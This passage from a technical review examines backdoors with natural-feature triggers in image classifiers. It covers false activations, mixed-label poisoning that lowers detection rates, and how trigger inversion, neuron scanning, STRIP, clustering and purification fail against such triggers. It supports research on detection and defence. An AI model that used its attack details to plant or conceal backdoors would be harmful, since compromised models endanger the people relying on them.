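Sometimes a picture activates the backdoor without obviously resembling the trigger. Berta and colleagues observed this while preparing models to test a method of detecting backdoors. For each poisoned CIFAR-10 model, they added all the pictures from one group of related CIFAR-100 classes to one of the ten original classes. They then showed the model pictures from the remaining CIFAR-100 groups, which were neither part of the backdoor nor examples of the ten classes. They ran a similar test on models trained on a small subset of ImageNet.

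In many cases, the poisoned class served almost as a catch-all for these unfamiliar pictures. Clean models also favoured some classes when given unfamiliar pictures, so such a preference does not prove that a model has a backdoor. A likely reason for the effect is that a classifier has to choose one of its ten labels, and only the poisoned class has training pictures that include things from outside the ordinary task.

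The attacker faces a dilemma because backdoor pictures that overlap little with the ordinary task protect clean accuracy but may also teach the model to give the target label to anything unfamiliar. A street camera records many things outside the listed classes, but a standard validation set contains only those classes. It would therefore not reveal the problem, and the poisoned models were as accurate as the clean ones.

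The effect may be weaker for a single object such as a bandana. A CIFAR-100 group has 2,500 varied training pictures, so backdoor examples made up a third of the poisoned class. The results show how the pictures were distributed among the classes but do not give an overall rate of false activation.

In the 2021 face study, when the model with the earring backdoor misidentified someone without earrings, it tended to choose the target person. The model largely ignored the earrings, and the researchers think it instead associated other facial features in the poisoned pictures with the target. A defender could look for this pattern of errors without knowing the trigger.

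Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, describe a mechanism that could explain why unrelated pictures activate a backdoor. They average a network's internal features over pictures with the trigger (μ_trig) and without it (μ_clean), and define the backdoor direction as

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

Anything that moves a picture's features far enough in this direction can produce the target label. Suppose a network has two features, which average (1, 1) without the trigger and (4, 5) with it. The direction from the first average to the second, scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8). Measured along it, the average clean picture scores 1.4 and the average triggered picture scores 6.4. A picture without the trigger whose features are (3, 4) scores 5, most of the way from the clean average to the triggered one, regardless of what it shows.

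Abad and colleagues searched for small pixel changes that raise this score and found patterns that looked nothing like the original trigger but succeeded more than 90% of the time. Some still worked after a defence had made the original trigger useless. This shows that the backdoor responds to more than its original trigger, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary photographs activate it by accident. The original triggers were conventional patterns, and a deliberate search can find inputs that ordinary photographs would almost never resemble.

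### Correct labels make the rule narrower

If correctly labelled eyeglasses can stop a backdoor from responding to other sunglasses, an attacker can add such examples on purpose. To try this with the bandana, researchers in the face study photographed their volunteers in five other bandanas, added the pictures with correct labels and retrained the models. False activations from the 26 accessories fell considerably, although some remained.

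Ma, Li and colleagues did the same with their T-shirt. Their training pictures included people in black and yellow versions of the shirt, annotated normally. The detector still found people wearing the shirt in two other colours that were not in the training pictures. It also found people in the blue shirt when they walked away from the camera and the bear was out of sight. The backdoor therefore seems to require both the colour and the bear, although the researchers do not report testing other blue shirts with a picture on the front.

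Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, measured how much correct labels help. In their mixed label attack, the backdoor is meant to affect only certain source classes. The attacker adds the trigger to some pictures from those classes and gives them the target label, but also adds it to pictures from the other non-target classes and keeps their correct labels. The model then learns to respond to the trigger only in pictures from a source class.

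The researchers measure unintended errors as collateral damage, the share of pictures from the other classes that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is present. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with one source class, a small patch as the trigger and 50 falsely labelled pictures (0.1% of the training set). The last column gives the share of trials in which the researchers' own detector found the backdoor and identified its target.

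| Correctly labelled pictures with the trigger | Attack success | Collateral damage | Clean accuracy | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2% | 54.3% | 91.8% | 96% |
| 25 | 93.6% | 29.3% | 91.1% | 76% |
| 50 | 92.1% | 24.6% | 90.9% | 70% |
| 100 | 87.1% | 12.5% | 90.6% | 62% |
| 150 | 88.9% | 11.8% | 90.9% | 46% |

With 150 correctly labelled pictures, collateral damage fell by more than three quarters, while the attack's success rate fell by about three points and clean accuracy by one. The narrower rule also made the backdoor much harder to detect, because it left the defender with less evidence.

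Yang and colleagues tried mixed labels only with conventional patterns: the patch, a faint chessboard, one or a few altered pixels, and a blended patch. The same method should work with a natural trigger, and an annotator would not have to edit any pictures. To make jeans trigger the backdoor only in pictures of motorcycles, the annotator could relabel pictures of motorcycles and jeans as "guitar" and keep the correct labels on pictures of umbrellas and jeans. But natural objects vary more than a fixed patch, so the attacker might need more examples of each kind.

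### The missing measurement

Most papers on natural-feature triggers report clean accuracy and attack success, neither of which measures how often the backdoor would fire by accident. The exceptions address this only in part. The umbrella experiments counted frames that nearly satisfied the rule, and the tests that combined a white square with an attribute such as glasses measured the square and the attribute separately.

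Research on other kinds of model offers examples to follow. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) ran 5,000 ordinary queries through each of its backdoored language models. One-word triggers fired falsely on 0.8% to 1.2% of the queries, and triggers of two or three words on 0.1% to 0.3%. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested image generators with prompts that contained only part of the trigger's meaning. These prompts activated the backdoor in one generator 78% of the time, and 3% of the time after the attackers added a training term to discourage such activations.

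The most useful measurement would be a false-activation rate on a large, unfiltered sample of pictures from where the model will be used, including objects outside its list of classes. Researchers would run the same pictures through the poisoned model and a clean one trained in the same way, then count those that only the poisoned model wrongly assigns to the target class. The clean model matters because some confusion occurs without an attack. Dao and colleagues found that a model trained without poisoned pictures mistook one volunteer in sunglasses for another 26% of the time.

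The researchers should then sort the false activations into pictures with the real trigger, pictures with something similar and pictures with neither. The sample has to be large, because finding no false activations in N pictures only shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/N. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 pictures with no false activations.

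## Backdoors and spurious correlations

Unpoisoned models also make systematic mistakes. A classifier may learn to associate grass with "cow", for example, because most cows in its training pictures stand on grass. This is a spurious correlation, a link that holds in the training data but is not part of what the label means. A backdoor with a natural-feature trigger also links a feature to a label. The finished model's weights do not show how a link got there, so it can be hard to tell a backdoor from an accidental correlation in the dataset.

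### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues planted a backdoor in an ImageNet classifier using computer-generated hats. They pasted the hats onto varying numbers of cat pictures without changing the labels, so anyone checking the training set would find these pictures correctly labelled. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the model more likely to predict "cat".

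In their second example, adding a small tennis ball to a picture makes an ordinary ImageNet classifier more likely to predict "tennis ball", even though nobody has tampered with the training data. An attacker could therefore use the ball much like a planted trigger.

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the neuron-stimulating scanner of the same name, provides a third example. From some unattacked CIFAR-10 models, the scanner reconstructed patterns that look like antlers, which most deer in CIFAR-10 have. These patterns make the model label other pictures "deer". They worked on up to 80% of pictures, which appears to mean eight out of ten, because the scanner had only one picture for each of the ten classes. Of 20 unattacked models with the VGG design, only two reached 80%, and most were below 65%.

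Of these three features, only the hat is unrelated to its label. Most of the deer do have antlers. The tennis ball is really in the picture, and the answer "tennis ball" counts as wrong mainly because ImageNet allows one label per picture. This example shows that an attacker can exploit a feature that is relevant to its label, but it is a poor example of a spurious correlation.

The hat has a different weakness, which is that software pasted it into the pictures, so the model may have learned some trace of the pasting. The composite attack used mixed pictures to solve this problem. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that more careful editing would make their pictures look more natural. Photographs of cats in real hats would be a better test.

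### Why a defender has to assume something

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. For example, a dataset might contain 100 pictures of cats in hats because an attacker added the hats or because cat owners dress up their pets. If the pictures are identical in both cases, training produces the same model, and any test that examines only the data and the model must give the same answer, which is wrong in one of the two cases.

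Statisticians can detect planted data in some other settings because they assume that honest data follow a known kind of distribution, such as a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Defences against backdoors therefore rely on other assumptions, each of which an attack or an ordinary dataset can violate:

| Assumption | What violates it |
|---|---|
| Poisoned pictures form a separate group in the network's internal representations | An attacker who knows this and makes them blend in |
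| The trigger is small or has a simple shape | A hat |
| Poisoned pictures do not help the model classify clean ones | Poisoned pictures with correct labels |
| Each honest feature the model needs occurs in more pictures than the attacker can change | Useful features that occur in only a few pictures |

The argument is weaker when the labels are false. Spotting a green car labelled "bird" also relies on an assumption, that people know what a bird looks like, but that assumption is very safe. When the images are correctly labelled cats in hats, the defender has no assumption as reliable. The argument therefore shows only that a detector works when its assumptions fit the attack, not that detection is hopeless.

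### Measuring the strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To make this precise, they treat a feature φ as a function that returns 1 for a picture that has the feature and 0 for any other. Its support, Φ(S), is the set of examples in the training set S for which φ returns 1.

The margin measures the model's output on an example. It is the logit of the example's label minus the highest logit of any other class. When the margin is positive, the model predicts that label. For an image that the attacker has mislabelled, the margin uses the attacker's label.

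The output function g(k) is the average margin on examples with the feature when the model trains on a random part of the data that contains exactly k such examples. The example being tested is never one of the k. The strength of the feature is the change that one more example makes:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The invented figures below compare a planted trigger with grass:

| k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
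|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(k), trigger | −4.0 | −2.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| s(k), trigger | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | – |
| g(k), grass | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| s(k), grass | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | – |

With three poisoned examples, the average margin becomes positive, so the model tends to give new pictures with the trigger the attacker's label. The margin for pictures with grass is positive from the start, but it hardly changes because the model recognises those pictures by other features. Strength therefore measures how much the model learns from one more example, rather than how confident it is. Features that are not part of an attack can also be strong, and Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where each extra picture helps the model a great deal.

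In one experiment, researchers added a small red square to 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, relabelled those images as one class, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Models trained on more poisoned images had higher margins on other poisoned images, while margins on clean images stayed flat.

### The strongest-feature detector

Let p be the number of training examples with the trigger, and α the share of the data in each random part. The assumption is that, for some δ > 0,

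s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_φ(αp) + δ

for every other feature φ that also has p examples. The justification is that g(0) must be low, or the model would already be compromised, and g(p) must be high, or the attack would fail. The trigger's output must therefore rise somewhere in between.

That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that the rise happens near αp, or that no feature rises faster than the one the attacker planted. Khaddaj and colleagues respond to the second point that a stronger unplanted feature would make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a defence to flag the planted one first. This changes the aim of the defence from finding evidence of tampering to finding whatever an attacker could best exploit.

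The detector estimates strength with datamodels. A datamodel is a linear formula that predicts the margin on one picture from which pictures were used in training. It gives each training picture a weight, which is roughly how much including that picture raises the margin. The estimated strength of a set of pictures is the average weight that its members have in one another's datamodels, minus the average weight that pictures outside the set have in the members' datamodels.

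The method has five steps:

1. Train 100,000 networks on random parts of the data and fit a datamodel for every training picture.
2. Pick a set size k and start with a random set of that size. Keep making the swap that raises its strength most, until no swap helps.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times for each of several sizes.
4. Score each picture by how often it ends up in a final set, with each appearance counting 1/k.
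5. Remove the 10% of pictures with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned pictures are the single best set if

δ > 2pCε^(1/2)n^(1/4)

where n is the number of training pictures, ε bounds the datamodels' mean squared error and C is a constant. This condition becomes harder to meet as p grows. The required gap is proportional to p, while the attack needs less strength per picture because the same total rise in margin is spread over more of them. Finding the best set is also NP-hard, so the search in step 2 may miss it. The case for the detector therefore rests mainly on experiments.

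The researchers tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy for four of them on test pictures that contain the trigger. High accuracy means the defence worked. ISPL is an earlier defence that assumes poisoned pictures do not help the model with clean ones.

| Attack and share of training set poisoned | No defence | ISPL | Strongest-feature detector | Clean accuracy, before and after detector |
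|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 1.5% | 19.9% | 86.2% | 85.1% | 86.6%, 85.1% |
| False labels, 5% | 12.9% | 85.8% | 83.1% | 86.7%, 83.4% |
| Correct labels, subject also perturbed, 5% | 41.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% | 87.1%, 84.9% |
| Correct labels, trigger only, 10% | 52.1% | 71.3% | 84.7% | 86.9%, 84.8% |

The detector restored accuracy on triggered pictures to between 83% and 85% in all eight tests, but ISPL did slightly better in six of them and reduced clean accuracy less. The new detector did better only against the two attacks that added a trigger to correctly labelled pictures and changed nothing else. It also removes 5,000 pictures from the training set, of which at least 4,250 are harmless when 1.5% of the set is poisoned.

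The 5% attack with false labels at first violated the assumption. A random half of the data still contained about 1,250 poisoned pictures, more than the model needed to learn the trigger, so adding another made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. A poisoned picture ranked above a clean one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Training on random 30% portions instead raised this to 99%. The researchers could see the problem because they knew which pictures they had poisoned, but a defender would not know this and might choose the wrong portion size.

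All eight attacks used artificial triggers, such as a black pixel or a small black square. A natural trigger would probably be harder to find because it looks different in every picture, so the model learns less from each example. Wenger and colleagues needed 625 poisoned pictures for a backdoor that worked about two thirds of the time. If the average margin rose by 5 over those 625 pictures, the mean strength would be 0.008. By comparison, a rare dog breed with 20 pictures, whose margin rose by 6, would have a mean strength of 0.3.

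The formal assumption compares only features with the same number of examples, but the search tries several set sizes and gives smaller sets more weight. The search could therefore select the rare breed and miss the backdoor. The defence would then delete the pictures the model most needs to recognise that breed. CIFAR-10 has ten broad classes of equal size, so it is an easy test in this respect.

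### Weaknesses in models that nobody attacked

Normally trained models often learn features that work like triggers. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues searched 56 models downloaded from the internet, 40 of them for images, and found 315 "natural backdoors", with at least one in every model. Their definition covers any weakness, planted or not, that meets four conditions: the model is accurate, a fixed transformation makes it give the wrong label, the same transformation works on most inputs, and a person still sees the original class.

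Researchers looked for counterparts to published attacks. The table gives average success rates across 20 unattacked CIFAR-10 models, using the best of five or six target labels for each model.

| Kind of trigger | Average success |
|---|---|
| Half of the picture replaced, as in the composite attack | 99.95% |
| Sunset-like change of style, as in DFST | 89.8% |
| Small patch | 88.3% |
| Reflection, as in Refool | 79.7% |
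| Colour filter | 68.0% |
| Slight warping of the image | 31.5% |

The composite result is the least surprising, because replacing half of a picture often changes what a person would call it. That makes it doubtful that the fourth condition holds. The 79.7% for reflections is more striking because it falls within the 75% to 92% range that Refool achieved on models trained to respond to its reflections. However, the datasets differ, and Tao and colleagues used an optimiser to find patterns that exploit each model, whereas a planted backdoor responds to a reflection the attacker chose beforehand.

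Despite their name, these natural backdoors mostly have artificial triggers, patterns that an attacker has to compute and edit into the image file. The weakness seems to come from the data, though, because patterns computed using three CIFAR-10 networks also worked on five others with different designs, usually more than 70% of the time.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that unedited photographs can have the same effect for ImageNet. They call a spurious feature "harmful" if it alone can make the model predict a class when no object of that class is present, which is close to the definition of a trigger with a target label. They split a network's score for each class into components that respond to different kinds of pictures. It took a person about 13 hours to look through the ten most suspicious components for each of the 1,000 classes. After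 a second person checked the results, 322 harmful features in 233 classes remained.

Four different classifiers labelled photographs of bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus plants "koala". They answered "hummingbird" even for some feeders with bees on them, although "bee" is an ImageNet class. Feeders are clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures (roughly 190). Dao and colleagues altered a similar share of the target class, 10%, in their clean-label attack. An ordinary dataset can therefore contain as many examples of a spurious correlation as a deliberate attack would add. Standard test pictures rarely show a feeder without a bird, so they do not reveal that a classifier relies on the feeder.

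Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 features, all without the class object. They measured how often a model assigns the class a higher probability for a picture of the class than for a picture showing only the feature. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5. Models trained only on the standard ImageNet classes scored between 0.63 and 0.88, and those first trained on larger collections scored between 0.88 and 0.92. More varied data therefore seems to help without solving the problem. The researchers kept only pictures that at least two of their four classifiers had got wrong, so these scores do not measure how often models misclassify ordinary photographs of the features.

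Weaknesses like these may also make clean models look backdoored. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme in which teams competed to detect backdoored models. In nine of the 12 rounds analysed, at least half of the teams misjudged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. The researchers suspected that natural weaknesses were the cause but did not confirm it. Many of these models had also gone through heavier adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small hostile changes to its inputs and may itself have confused the detectors.

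### Where to draw the line

Intent, false labels, strength and exploitability could each separate a backdoor from a spurious correlation. They give different answers for the three cases below:

| Possible dividing line | Hats pasted on cats | Tennis ball | Green cars labelled "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone intended the rule | Yes | No | Yes |
| Some training labels are false | No | No | Yes |
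| The feature is strong | Depends on the number of hats | Probably not | Probably |
| An attacker can exploit it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The word "backdoor" usually implies that someone created it on purpose. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov include this intent in their definition, in which an attacker trains the model on a second task alongside its ordinary one. But intent is not a property of the model or the data. A faulty labelling program that labelled green cars as birds would produce the same model as an attacker who made the same changes.

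False labels don't reliably separate backdoors from spurious correlations, although they are easier to check. Defining backdoors by false labels would exclude the hats, Refool and every other clean-label attack, and would include honest labelling mistakes.

By the formal definition of strength, the tennis ball is probably a weak feature, even though adding a ball to a picture has a large effect. ImageNet has about 1,280 training pictures per class, so half of the data would include about 640 tennis balls, and training on one more would change the model very little. Nobody appears to have measured the strength of any of these three features, but strength depends on how many examples of a feature the data already contain, which has little to do with whether someone tampered with the data.

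An attacker can exploit all three cases, so exploitability does not distinguish between them. It is still the right test for deciding whether a model is safe to use.

A better way to separate backdoors from spurious correlations is to ask whether a change to the training process caused the rule. If so, the rule should disappear when the owner undoes the change and retrains the model. This should happen with the hats and the green cars, but the tennis ball involves no change to undo. The test also counts the faulty labelling program, which is reasonable because the owner would want to repair the dataset either way. The test is difficult to apply because it requires an unaltered copy of the data, or at least a good idea of what a model trained on such data would do.

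### Whether the distinction matters

*EX-RAY* (2021) argues for distinguishing natural backdoors from planted ones. Two similar species of bird may always be easy to confuse, so a model that separates them may have an unavoidable natural backdoor. The model's creator does not deserve blame for it, and users can allow for the weakness. A planted backdoor is evidence that someone interfered with the model, and that person may have made other changes too.

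An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose the trigger and the target label, whereas one who exploits a natural backdoor is limited to the associations the model learned from its dataset. These are seldom useful to an attacker, as when a bird feeder causes an image to be classified as a hummingbird. Tao and colleagues found that methods that remove planted backdoors by pruning or repairing unusual neurons hardly affected natural ones, which they attribute to natural backdoors using the same features as normal classification. However, those methods were designed mainly for artificial triggers. A planted backdoor that responds to jeans or hats might also use ordinary features, so this difference may not hold for natural-feature triggers.

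The argument against distinguishing backdoors from spurious correlations is that the cause of an error makes no difference to the person harmed. A car that misreads a stop sign is dangerous whether or not someone planned the error. Some recent research treats the two problems together. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) applies one correction method to both, and *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) suggests that defences against each could be adapted for the other. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which studies models that read computer code, takes a middle position. It explains natural backdoors as shortcuts learned from clean but biased data, but still separates them from backdoors that an attacker implants.

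Ignoring weaknesses that look natural would also help attackers. Liu, Lee and colleagues suggest that a scanner could reduce false alarms by checking whether a reconstructed trigger appears in harmless pictures of the target class. Antlers appear in pictures of deer, so the scanner would accept them. But if the comparison pictures came from a poisoned training set containing cats in hats, the scanner would accept a hat trigger too. The check is much safer with pictures from a separate, trusted source, because few of the cats would be wearing hats.

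## Why trigger inversion and input purification miss natural triggers

A defender who has only the finished model cannot inspect the training labels, but can still test the model or clean the pictures that go into it. Trigger inversion searches for a small change that pushes all inputs into one class, and treats an unusually small one as a sign of a backdoor. Input purification removes or rewrites suspicious parts of a picture before the model classifies it. Both methods suit triggers that are foreign to the picture, such as a pasted patch, but are poorly suited to natural triggers such as jeans and umbrellas, which belong in ordinary photographs.

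### How Neural Cleanse finds a patch

The best-known form of trigger inversion comes from *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which gives the example of a face recogniser that identifies anyone as Bill Gates when a particular symbol is in the picture. If adding one symbol to any photograph produces the same answer, a defender can find a similar pattern by searching.

The search adjusts a pattern p, which is a full-size picture, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. The mask sets how much of the pattern shows through:

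x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Where m is 0, the original pixel stays, and where m is 1, the pattern replaces it. For a class t, the program looks for the m and p that minimise

(average loss on the altered pictures, with t as the label) + λ‖m‖₁

The first term is small when the model assigns the altered pictures to t. In the second term, ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. λ sets the penalty for a large mask. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) uses a version with λ = 0.02 and up to 300 steps per class. This version stops early once the model's mean confidence in t reaches 99%, and it adds a small term that favours smooth masks.

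The defender repeats the search for every class and compares the mask sizes. A normal class should need a large mask, because the pattern has to outweigh whatever each picture shows. The target class of a patch backdoor needs a mask only about as large as the patch. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes how that study and others measure the difference, with an anomaly index:

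index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. Unlike a standard deviation, it hardly changes when one value is extreme. For normally distributed data, 1.4826 × MAD is about one standard deviation. Defenders usually treat an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

The invented mask sizes below are for two ten-class models that classify 32×32-pixel images. In both models, the attacker's target label is "bird".

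| Class | Mask size, patch trigger | Mask size, natural trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 88 | 88 |
| Car | 94 | 94 |
| Bird | 12 | 74 |
| Cat | 76 | 76 |
| Deer | 81 | 81 |
| Dog | 90 | 90 |
| Frog | 97 | 97 |
| Horse | 85 | 85 |
| Ship | 102 | 102 |
| Truck | 79 | 79 |

The median is 86.5 in both columns and the MAD is 7.5, so the denominator is 11.1. With the patch, "bird" has an index of 74.5 / 11.1 = 6.7, well above the threshold. With the natural trigger, its index is 12.5 / 11.1 = 1.1. "Bird" still has the smallest mask, but that alone doesn't indicate a backdoor, since some class always has the smallest. To cross the threshold, its mask would have to be smaller than about 64.

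*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes an index above 2 as 95% confidence that the model has a backdoor. This overstates the confidence because the defender tests every class. If the mask sizes of clean classes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of them would be more than two standard deviations below the mean, and roughly one in five clean ten-class models would have at least one mask that small.

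Neural Cleanse finds patch triggers, though with many false alarms. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, ran it on 40 CIFAR-10 models with fixed artificial triggers. Their figures imply that it identified 37 of the 40 target classes and also flagged about 35 clean classes. Its failures on natural triggers therefore need to be explained by properties of those triggers.

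### Why a natural trigger leaves no small mask

The method assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed pattern that does not resemble the features of ordinary classes.

Jeans violate the first assumption because they vary in colour, cut and position, so no single set of pixels represents them. The search could reconstruct one pair of jeans in one place, but this would take far more pixels than a square in the corner, and the model might not respond to that pair. Wenger and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on models with jeans, fences, doormats, wheels and chairs as triggers. It flagged the correct target label in 16% of them, compared with the 10% expected from picking one of ten labels at random.

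A reflection violates the assumption that the trigger is small, because a mask that imitates a faint overlay needs a low value at every pixel. A value of 0.2 across 32 by 32 pixels adds up to 205, twice the largest mask in the example. For each of their five datasets, Liu and colleagues scanned a model containing their reflection backdoor, and the index stayed below 2 every time.

When the trigger is a pair of familiar objects, it consists of features the model already uses. Suppose a backdoored model classifies any image containing both an aeroplane and a car as "bird". To get every image classified as a bird, trigger inversion can add either bird-like features or an aeroplane and a car. Neither change is much smaller than those required for other classes, so the backdoor gives the search no useful shortcut.

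Lin and colleagues tracked the size of the smallest mask during the search. The mask shrank quickly in a model with a patch backdoor, but it stayed larger in a clean model and in one with their composite backdoor, at a similar size in both. They saw the same pattern in ten other models. The table gives the anomaly indices, averaged over ten runs of the scanner.

| Task | Clean model | Model with composite backdoor |
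|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 1.37 | 1.26 |
| Traffic signs | 1.57 | 1.60 |
| Faces | No result | No result |

The face models have 1,283 classes, and the scan had not finished after four days. Lin and colleagues conclude that neither scanner they tried can detect any of their backdoors. Their results don't fully support this, because the unfinished scan doesn't show whether the backdoors in the face models would have been found.

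Ordinary features can also produce small masks in classes that nobody attacked, as antlers do for deer. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the pattern Neural Cleanse reconstructed from a CIFAR-10 model resembled an aeroplane and made the model predict "airplane". If the deer class in the invented example had a mask of 55 instead of 81, the index would be 2.4 for "deer" and 0.9 for "bird", and the defender would investigate the wrong class.

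### Looking for a guilty neuron

ABS, the neuron-stimulating scanner, raises the activation of one neuron at a time and checks whether the score of one label climbs regardless of the input picture. When it finds such a neuron, it searches for a pattern or image filter that activates it, then applies that pattern or filter to ordinary pictures. If most of them then receive the same label, ABS reports a backdoor. Liu, Lee and colleagues report detection rates above 90% in most of their tests, using only one picture per class.

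This works when a few neurons respond to the trigger and to little else. A patch tends to produce such neurons because it is new to the network and training links it strongly to a single label. A composite trigger mostly reuses neurons that already respond to aeroplanes and cars. Lin and colleagues measured the largest rise in activation in each hidden layer when the trigger appeared, and found that it was much greater for a patch than for their pair of objects.

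On CIFAR-10, ABS detected the backdoor only when the model had learned the seam between the two halves of each picture, an artificial feature like a patch. The version of ABS used could only scan CIFAR-10 models, so the finding covers one of the seven tasks.

### Checking pictures and training data

STRIP examines each picture as it arrives. It blends the picture with a set of random clean ones and measures how much the model's answers vary, using the entropy

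H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i. If the model is certain of one class, H is 0. If it divides its confidence equally among four, H is 2. A strong patch keeps producing the target label after blending, so a picture with unusually low entropy is suspicious.

When STRIP blends a picture with a street scene at half strength, jeans are much harder to see than a solid white square. The added objects interfere with the jeans as much as with the rest of the picture, so the classifier's answers vary about as much as they would for a harmless photograph. STRIP found 4% of the poisoned pictures in Wenger and colleagues' tests. If it were set to flag 5% of harmless pictures, flagging pictures at random would work about as well. Ma, Wang and colleagues found that STRIP caught 87% to 88% of pictures with fixed artificial triggers.

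Activation clustering and spectral signatures need the training data. Both methods run the images of one class through the network and record its internal representations, on the assumption that poisoned images produce different representations from genuine ones.

Activation clustering divides these representations into two groups and checks how cleanly they separate. If a white square is the trigger in every poisoned picture in the class "dog", those pictures should form a tight group. But the pictures with jeans that end up under a label such as "guitar" show many different subjects, so a division into two could just as easily separate vehicles from everything else. They also outnumber the genuine guitars, so a defender who assumes the smaller group is the poison would remove the genuine guitars. Activation clustering found 9.7% of the poison on average, with a standard deviation of 10.8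 points.

Spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Madry published in 2018, looks for outliers along one direction. With r for the representation of one picture, r̄ for the class average and v for the direction in which the class varies most, each picture scores

((r − r̄) · v)²

The defender discards the highest-scoring pictures and retrains the classifier. This method flagged 65% of the poisoned pictures, by far the best result of the four defences Wenger and colleagues tried. But retraining without the flagged pictures lowered the attack's success by only 4% on average.

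The number of poisoned pictures explains much of this. The training set contains 625, so a filter that finds 65% of them leaves about 219, almost as many as the 250 genuine pictures in the target class. If the filter removed nothing else, the poison would still make up 8% of the remaining data. A filter has to find nearly all of the poison to disable a backdoor that started with so many examples. Wenger and colleagues also do not report how many harmless pictures the filter flagged, which makes the 65% hard to judge.

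### Why purification keeps the trigger

A purifier has to leave ordinary pictures recognisable, or the classifier becomes useless. Let c(x) stand for what picture x shows, including its objects, their attributes and their arrangement. An ideal purifier P may change the pixels but keeps the content:

c(P(x)) = c(x)

A semantic trigger is part of c(x). A green car in the picture is still there after purification, so the backdoor fires. The purifier could prevent this only by changing what the picture shows, for example by repainting the car silver. Repainting cars but not umbrellas would require already knowing the trigger.

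Some purifiers, such as Februus, use a heat map to find the area that most influenced the model's prediction, remove it and fill the gap with an image generator. SentiNet uses a similar heat map for detection, pasting the influential area onto clean pictures and flagging the original image if their labels all change to the same one. When the trigger is a patch, the influential area is the patch itself, but for a person under an umbrella it probably includes both the person and the umbrella, so cutting it out would remove the pedestrian the car needs to see.

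A reflection causes a different problem because it has no compact region to cut out. Liu and colleagues made heat maps for a few pictures with their trigger and found that the model's attention moved only slightly away from the subject. The two other attacks they compared, which use computed perturbations and faint stripes, moved it much further. A purifier that relied on the heat map for a reflection would probably erase part of the traffic sign and leave most of the reflection. This conclusion rests on a few examples, and Liu and colleagues did not run Februus or SentiNet.

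Other purifiers regenerate the whole picture with a generator trained on ordinary photographs, which makes the picture more like those photographs. This may remove a white square in the corner, but it would tend to keep a natural trigger such as jeans on a motorcyclist, because ordinary photographs often show motorcyclists in jeans.

Whether purification misses a natural trigger depends on where the trigger is. A purifier that kept only the main subject and replaced everything around it would remove a trigger such as a pair of jeans next to a guitar, but not one such as the colour of a car. It would also have to find the subject before the image was classified, and it would remove background that the classifier may need.

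### Removing reflections

The argument does not apply to an optical trigger such as a reflection, which is not part of what the picture is meant to show. A program can in principle remove the reflection and leave the subject intact. Liu and colleagues tried this, assuming that the defender already knows the trigger is a reflection. They ran an existing reflection-removal method on the poisoned training data and retrained the model.

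| Dataset | Attack success before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 91.67% | 85.01% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 85.70% | 77.78% |
| Chinese traffic signs | 91.70% | 83.09% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 81.30% | 68.42% |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet | 82.11% | 36.93% |
| ImageNet subset, DenseNet | 75.16% | 28.07% |

On traffic signs, the removal method evidently left enough of the reflection for the model to learn from. On ImageNet it more than halved the attack's success rate, so the 85% for German signs, which Liu and colleagues give in the main text, is the defence's worst result. They suspect that natural noise in the ImageNet pictures weakens every kind of trigger. They don't give the success rate for a model trained entirely without reflections, so it is unclear how much of the remaining success comes from the backdoor.

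In the same kind of test, the success rates of attacks with stripes and computed perturbations fell to between 1% and 32%. The comparison is biased in favour of reflections, at least against stripes, because the researchers subtracted the exact stripe pattern they had added, while the reflection-removal program had to estimate what to remove.

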